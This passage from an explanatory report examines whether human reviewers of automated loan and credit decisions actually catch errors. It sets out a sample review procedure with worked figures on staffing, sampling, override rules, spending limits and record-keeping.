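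Changing reviewers' incentives had mixed effects. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began evaluating officers partly on the quality of the loans they approved, such as the default rate. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, and that personal ties and pressure to approve loans did less damage. But fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage than before. The bonus scheme gave officers a reason to be careful but did not give them more time.

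### Who takes the blame, and what else review is for

Critics argue that a law requiring human oversight can make things worse by shifting blame to someone who could not have prevented the error. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes their attention and confidence. If an officer reviewing 60 files an hour signs a wrongful refusal, the employer can call it human error, much as Citigroup attributed its $444 billion order to an individual. A regulator that sees a signature on every file may also ask fewer questions about the model.

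One possible remedy is to give reviewers better conditions, such as the four in the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper, which come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists arguably met all four, since they made the final decision, could see details of how the model worked and earned money for being right. They still did worse than the model alone. The conditions may be necessary, but a firm that meets them has not shown that its reviewers catch errors.

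Walter (2023) proposed testing oversight and not relying on it if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm. This would be a better rule than requiring a signature on every file, though the tests would need to resemble the real job. Tests run in normal times might also undervalue human reviewers. Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, suggests that human underwriters protect lenders when conditions change in ways not covered by the model's training data. That is still a hypothesis, but a lender that dismissed all its underwriters could not quickly replace them in a crisis.

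Defenders of human review also reply that accuracy is not its only purpose. *The Illusion of Opting* itself argues that the central question is whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. The applicant with somebody else's debt in her file needs someone who can listen to her, look at the evidence and change the result. Human reviewers are also most likely to be accurate on appeal, because the applicant brings information the model did not have. HIIG, a German research institute, found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases.

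Being heard may matter to people even when the decision stays the same. This argument for human review is based on dignity and doesn't depend on an error rate, so the experiments cannot refute it. It applies only if the reviewer really listens, and it is a stronger argument for offering review to customers who want it than for checking every file without hearing from the customer.

Human involvement also affects whether people follow AI advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a large European savings bank gave some customers investment advice from AI alone and others AI advice on which a banker had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse, and their customers were more likely to follow it, especially on riskier decisions. Those customers ended up better off because the advice was good. If it had been bad, a banker who approved it without checking would have made customers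 more likely to follow bad advice.

Accountability is the hardest of these purposes to achieve through an individual reviewer. A named officer can explain and correct a decision in a way that a model cannot. But he does not set his own workload or choose the model, so it makes little sense to blame him for either. US credit and payments law already puts the duty on the firm, which can then be asked to prove that its reviewers had enough time and found errors when there were any.

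## A review procedure built from the cases, with worked numbers

A firm may have to prove that its reviewers had enough time and found errors, so it needs a review procedure that records this evidence. No court or regulator has set out a complete procedure, so the eight steps below combine terms that regulators ordered in particular cases, duties from the newer statutes, and inferences from what went wrong.

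| Step | Case behind it | Ordered or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort decisions by harm and reversibility | Bank of America's account freezes | Inferred |
| 2. Choose review before the decision, after it or on appeal | Schufa and Uber | Inferred, though several laws require review on request |
| 3. Give reviewers the file, the reasons and the power to change the result | Bank of America and Cigna | Bank of America must consider all relevant information; the rest comes from Colorado's statute |
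| 4. Set override rules and record reasons | Earnest | Controls and records ordered; the wording of the rule inferred |
| 5. Staff for the time a real review takes | Bank of America and Cigna | Adequate staffing ordered at Bank of America; minutes per file inferred |
| 6. Test the reviewers and the model | Earnest | Annual checks of both ordered; planted test files inferred |
| 7. Set hard limits and a power to stop | Citigroup and Knight Capital | Trading rules require both; inferred for lenders |
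| 8. Keep records that prove the review | Earnest and Canaccord Genuity | Four years of records ordered at Earnest; opening times inferred |

### Which decisions get a person

A hypothetical lender receives 12,000 applications for personal loans a month. Its software automatically approves 7,500, refuses 3,600, and sends the 900 closest to the cut-off to human reviewers with a recommendation. Lenders have long set aside a range of scores for human review. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for US bank examiners, describes ranges in which an applicant gets "additional judgmental review".

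The distance from the cut-off shows roughly how unsure the model is. The lender also has to sort its decisions by how badly a mistake would hurt the customer and whether the lender could undo it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in a draft from August, lists factors for deciding whether a human review is commercially reasonable: harm, reversibility, the cost of the review, the value of looking at more evidence, the firm's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. Under the draft, a firm would have had to prove that a review was unreasonable, and there was a presumption in the customer's favour for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Later versions replaced this text, but lenders anywhere can use the factors to help sort their decisions.

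A person who is refused a $2,000 holiday loan can usually apply elsewhere, so human review on request is probably enough unless the law requires more. Freezing the account that receives a customer's wages does serious harm within days, but the bank can reverse the freeze, so a person can review it afterward if they do so quickly. If software recommends foreclosing on a home, a person should make the decision before the lender acts.

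The timing of review also has legal consequences, as the Schufa and Uber cases showed. Choosing review on request does not lower the standard, because the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* rules out tokenistic review at either point. From January 2027, businesses covered by California's rules must generally either let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to someone who can overturn it, as Zweifel-Keegan explains.

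A lender can time its reviews correctly and still meaningfully review only its approvals. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. A loan officer might likewise read closely only the files he expects to approve. The refusals, which are the decisions most likely to end in a dispute, would then be effectively automated.

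On appeal, the reviewer should first work out what kind of review could change the result. The Colorado Department of Law draft distinguished two situations. If the software misread something, the firm might correct the error and run the decision again. If the software never had an important fact, someone has to read the customer's evidence. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer only confirms that the system worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold. That check is cheap and may be enough for a store card, but a lender that handled every appeal this way would never discover that a debt on a customer's record belongs to someone with a similar name.

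### What the reviewer sees, and when to override

Each of the 900 files should contain the application, the pay slips or bank statements, the credit report and the model's main reasons. The reviewer must be able to approve or refuse without asking a manager. For appeals, the Colorado draft also called for, where feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. A lender with two reviewers of equal rank can do this by having each handle appeals of the other's decisions.

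Earnest's underwriters had long lists of factors but no rule for exceptions. The FDIC manual describes an override as bringing in information that the scoring system did not consider, and it says a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". Based on this, the lender could allow an override when the reviewer can name a fact that the model lacked or had wrong and point to a document that shows it. For example, the model may have counted a car loan that the applicant paid off in May. "Good career prospects" would not be enough unless the lender has tested whether they predict repayment.

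Some files will have problems nobody foresaw. The lender can add an "other" category for these, as long as somebody reads every override in it.

Reviewers should also write a line when they agree with the recommendation. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a paragraph, a tired reviewer with 40 files left has a reason to agree. A line such as "pay slips match stated income, three missed payments confirmed" takes less than a minute, and a reviewer can't honestly write it without opening the documents.

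### How many reviewers

Reviewing 900 files a month at 12 minutes each takes 180 hours. Training, meetings, holidays and phone calls take up some of a full-time reviewer's paid hours. If that leaves 110 hours a month for files, two reviewers have 220 hours, 40 more than they need.

The lender should get the 12-minute figure by timing experienced people on real files before anyone sets a target. The figure is only an average. Perhaps 600 of the files take 8 minutes and the other 300 take 20. If the lender made the average a limit for each file, it would cut short the review of the 300 files that most need a person, while its monthly report still showed 12 minutes per file.

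Bank of America's order requires it to assess the risk of future surges, and other firms should do the same. If applications double, the two reviewers have 1,800 files and about 7 minutes for each. The lender can borrow trained staff, make applicants wait, or narrow the band so that fewer files reach a person. Any of these may be acceptable, but without a plan, the reviewers usually speed up by default.

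### Checking the decisions that nobody reviewed

Most of the lender's mistakes could be among the 11,100 automatic decisions. Suppose 1% of those decisions are wrong, meaning that a careful person with the whole file would have decided differently. That would affect 111 people a month. The lender picks 300 of the decisions at random and has someone work through each from the beginning. The chance that all 300 are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the check has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

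That is a good chance of detecting a problem, but the check is much less useful for estimating its size. It would find three errors on average, and finding one or five wouldn't be unusual. Even a month in which it finds none is compatible with an error rate of nearly 1%.

The 95% also holds only if the checker recognises every error. If the checker catches only 70% of errors, the chance of finding at least one error falls to 88%, and the lender would need to check about 427 decisions to get back to 95%.

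Another weakness of a random draw is that it picks mostly approvals. Only about 97 of the 300 would be refusals, and if 1% of refusals are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 62%. The lender will learn of many wrongful approvals from repayment records anyway, so it should probably draw most or all of its 300 from the refusals.

ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, expects firms to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. It helps to set the tolerance before the review, because a manager who has already seen six errors may find reasons to accept them. Suppose the lender investigates whenever a monthly sample of 300 contains six or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, chance alone will trigger an investigation about one month in twelve, rising to almost nine months in ten if the error rate is 3%.

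The lender should also test the model itself. The FDIC manual describes a simple test, which compares the share of borrowers who fall behind in each score range. That share should fall as scores rise. Overrides can distort the results. Applicants whom reviewers approved below the cut-off after seeing extra evidence may repay better than other people with the same score, which would make the cut-off look too strict. The lender should mark those loans and analyse them separately.

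### Whether the reviewers help

Suppose 45 of the 900 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of them fix about 32. If they also wrongly reverse 2% of the 855 correct recommendations, they add about 17 errors. The number of wrong decisions falls from 45 to about 31. That reduction is worth having, but the review takes 180 hours, or about 12.5 hours per net error removed.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the recommendations were before review. If a better model makes only 25 mistakes in 900, the same reviewers correct an average of 17.5 and introduce an average of 17.5 new ones, leaving average accuracy unchanged. That error rate, about 2.8% (0.02 divided by 0.72), is the break-even point. Below it, these reviewers make the decisions worse on average. A lender that improves its model should therefore check whether its review still helps.

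The count also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Suppose the 32 corrections all reverse wrongful refusals, and the 17 new errors are all loans the lender should not have made. If the lender considers a bad loan twice as harmful as a wrongful refusal, the review does slightly more harm than good (34 against 32). Customers may weigh the two errors differently from the lender, and a regulator almost certainly will.

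The 70% and the 2% are assumptions, and a real lender would have to measure them. To estimate the catch rate, it can plant old files with known errors among the real ones, say five a month for each reviewer. After six months the two reviewers will have seen 60, and if they caught 42, the catch rate is about 70%, give or take 12 percentage points. The planted files add two hours of reviewing a month. Reviewers should know that the lender does this, but not which files are planted.

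For the second, a colleague can decide the overridden files again. These reviewers override about 49 recommendations a month, and about a third of those overrides are mistakes, so they are worth rechecking. The colleague should also get 49 files in which the reviewer agreed with the software, without being told which files were overridden. If only overrides are rechecked, reviewers will soon learn to disagree with the software less often.

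The second reading of the 98 files takes about 20 hours. Suppose that, before the letters go out, it cancels half of the 17 mistaken reversals and wrongly cancels a tenth of the 32 good ones. The net gain rises from 14 decisions to about 20. Those 6 or so extra decisions are a large gain for 20 hours of work, given that the first 14 took 180 hours.

### Limits and a stop button for a lender

Citigroup's basket order and Knight Capital's router suggest two kinds of automatic limit, one on money and one on behaviour. Of 400 applications on an average day, the invented lender's software approves 250 and refuses 120 outright. If the average loan is $15,000, it lends $3.75 million a day, so a daily limit of $6 million would leave room for busy days and still stop a fault that kept approving loans.

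A limit on lending does not protect applicants whom the software wrongly refuses. To protect them, the lender could pause automatic refusals once they pass 160 in a day. Random variation alone would almost never raise the daily number from 120 to 160. If a faulty update raised the refusal rate from 30% to 45%, the pause would start before the end of the first day. Without the pause, the lender might not notice the fault until the monthly sample, after about 1,800 extra refusals.

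The employee on duty should be able to trigger the same pause, as at a trading firm. Reviewers can't take over while the system is stopped, because 400 files a day would take 80 hours of work. The applications would have to wait, which is tolerable for a few days because US lenders have 30 days to send a refusal notice. A bank that processes payments doesn't have that much time and would need a backup system.

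### Records that would convince a stranger

For each human review, the Colorado Department of Law draft would have required a record of:

- who the reviewer was, with their authority and training
- when the review took place
- what primary evidence was available, including anything the customer sent
- what the reviewer could see about the system's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors
- whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output, and why.

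The lender should also record the model version and which documents the reviewer opened. After Canaccord, the times should come from the software's log. Earnest's four years is a reasonable period for keeping these records, and is longer than Colorado's three.

A simple test is to give ten old files to someone from another department and ask them to explain each decision from the record alone. If they can explain only six, a regulator or judge will not be able to explain the other four either.

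### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Nominal review leaves traces in this data, but each trace can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The recommendations are right, and the reviewer agrees for reasons of their own | Planted errors; comparison with a colleague |
| Reviews that last seconds | The reviewer read the file earlier and was waiting for one document | Total time and documents opened for each file |
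| Overrides that differ by group | The model makes more mistakes about one group, or its members send more new evidence | Comparison of similar files; repayment |
| A sudden rise in overrides | The lender has just changed its model | Whether the rate falls again |

Under the assumptions above, a reviewer with 450 files should override about 24. Suppose one reviewer overrides 25 and the other 2. If the lender assigns files at random, easier files can't explain the difference. The second reviewer may still be right more often than the first, whose 25 overrides could include many mistakes. Ten planted errors would give strong evidence of whether the second reviewer is missing errors, because someone who normally catches 70% would almost never miss all ten.

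In his comments on Colorado's October draft, Crenshaw objected to a presumption against firms whenever the decision matched the software's output, because a trained reviewer may reach the same result on independent grounds. He wrote that the test "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". He is right that agreement alone does not show whether the reviewer exercised judgment. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an earlier suggestion from the UK regulator that avoids this problem. Under it, monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and also cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers can show this by writing one line of evidence for each file.

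Review times are easy to misread. A reviewer might spend 15 minutes on a file on Monday, ask for a missing pay slip, and close the file in ten seconds when it arrives on Thursday. A log that keeps only the last opening would show a ten-second review. The lender should add up the time from every opening, then look for patterns that the totals don't explain, such as 60 files closed within the same five minutes with no document opened in any of them. A fault in the log is almost the only innocent explanation for that.

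Differences between groups need the most care to interpret. Suppose the software recommends refusing 300 men and 200 women, and the reviewers approve 36 of the men (12%) and 12 of the women (6%). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. If the lender runs ten such comparisons every month, it should expect a false alarm roughly every four months. The lender should compare men and women with similar scores and similar evidence before accusing anyone of bias.

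The gap in override rates could even be justified. If the model wrongly marks down twice as many men as women in this group, good reviewers will correct twice as many decisions about men. Equal override rates would then mean the reviewers were missing errors about men or approving too many women. The lender has to read the files to tell whether the gap is justified. If the men were approved because of new pay slips and the women had sent pay slips too, the innocent explanation fails.

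Overrides can also rise for good reasons. The FDIC manual allows a temporary increase when a bank moves to a new scoring system that its staff do not yet trust. The bank needs to set a date by which the increase should end. If the override rate is still twice its old level after six months, either the new model is worse or the staff have stopped using it.

### What it costs, and when fewer reviews are better

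Public figures on the cost of review are scarce. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page notes that anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis within five days of publication. In the UK, the ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) includes the cost to organisations of learning the new guidance, and cites evidence that firms apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

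For the invented lender, the borderline files take 180 hours, the sample of 300 takes 60, the second reading takes 20 and the planted files take 2. If reviewers refuse about 500 of the 900, the lender refuses 4,100 people in total. If 2% of them appeal and each appeal takes 40 minutes, appeals add another 55 hours. The total is about 317 hours, so the lender needs a third reviewer. At $60 per hour of review, three reviewers cost $19,800 a month, or $1.65 per application.

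Reviewing all 12,000 applications would cost far more and, with these reviewers, would be harmful. Reviewing the 11,100 automatic decisions would take 2,220 hours and about 20 more people. If 1% of those decisions are wrong, the reviewers would correct about 78 of them but also change about 220 correct decisions to wrong ones. If the lender instead spread its three existing reviewers over all 12,000 applications, they would have about a minute and a half for each file and would probably do even worse.

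Even 900 files may be too many to review. Suppose the lender finds from its overrides and test samples that 35 of the 45 wrong recommendations are among the 450 files closest to the cut-off. The other 450 then have an error rate of 2.2%, below the break-even point, so reviewers spoil slightly more of them than they fix. Reviewing only the closest 450 raises the net gain from 14 to 16 and cuts the work from 180 hours to 90.

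It could spend the saved time on the same 450 files. If 24 minutes per file lets reviewers phone the applicant, and they then catch 85% of the errors and wrongly reverse only 1% of the correct decisions, they fix 30 errors and introduce 4, a net gain of 26 for the original 180 hours. Those rates are guesses about how much longer reviews would help. The experiments give some reason to hope for improvement when the extra time brings in new information, but little when the reviewer only rereads the same form.

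The other 450 applicants would no longer automatically get human review. In the EU or the UK, some decisions about them would therefore become solely automated, which would trigger the legal duties for such decisions.

Some insurers don't have this choice, because state law or their own contracts require a clinician to decide (the issue in the Cigna case). Reviewing everything is also sensible when there are few decisions and each could do lasting damage, or in the first weeks of a new model, when nobody knows its error rate. Those early reviews also measure the error rate, and the lender can cut them back once it knows that rate.

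Sampling is harder for small lenders because they need to check almost as many decisions as large ones. A lender with 1,200 applications a month would still have to check about 260 of its 1,110 automatic decisions to have the same 95% chance of finding an error. This would take 52 hours, compared with 18 hours for reviewing its 90 borderline files. The lender could spread the check over three months, but it would then find faults later.
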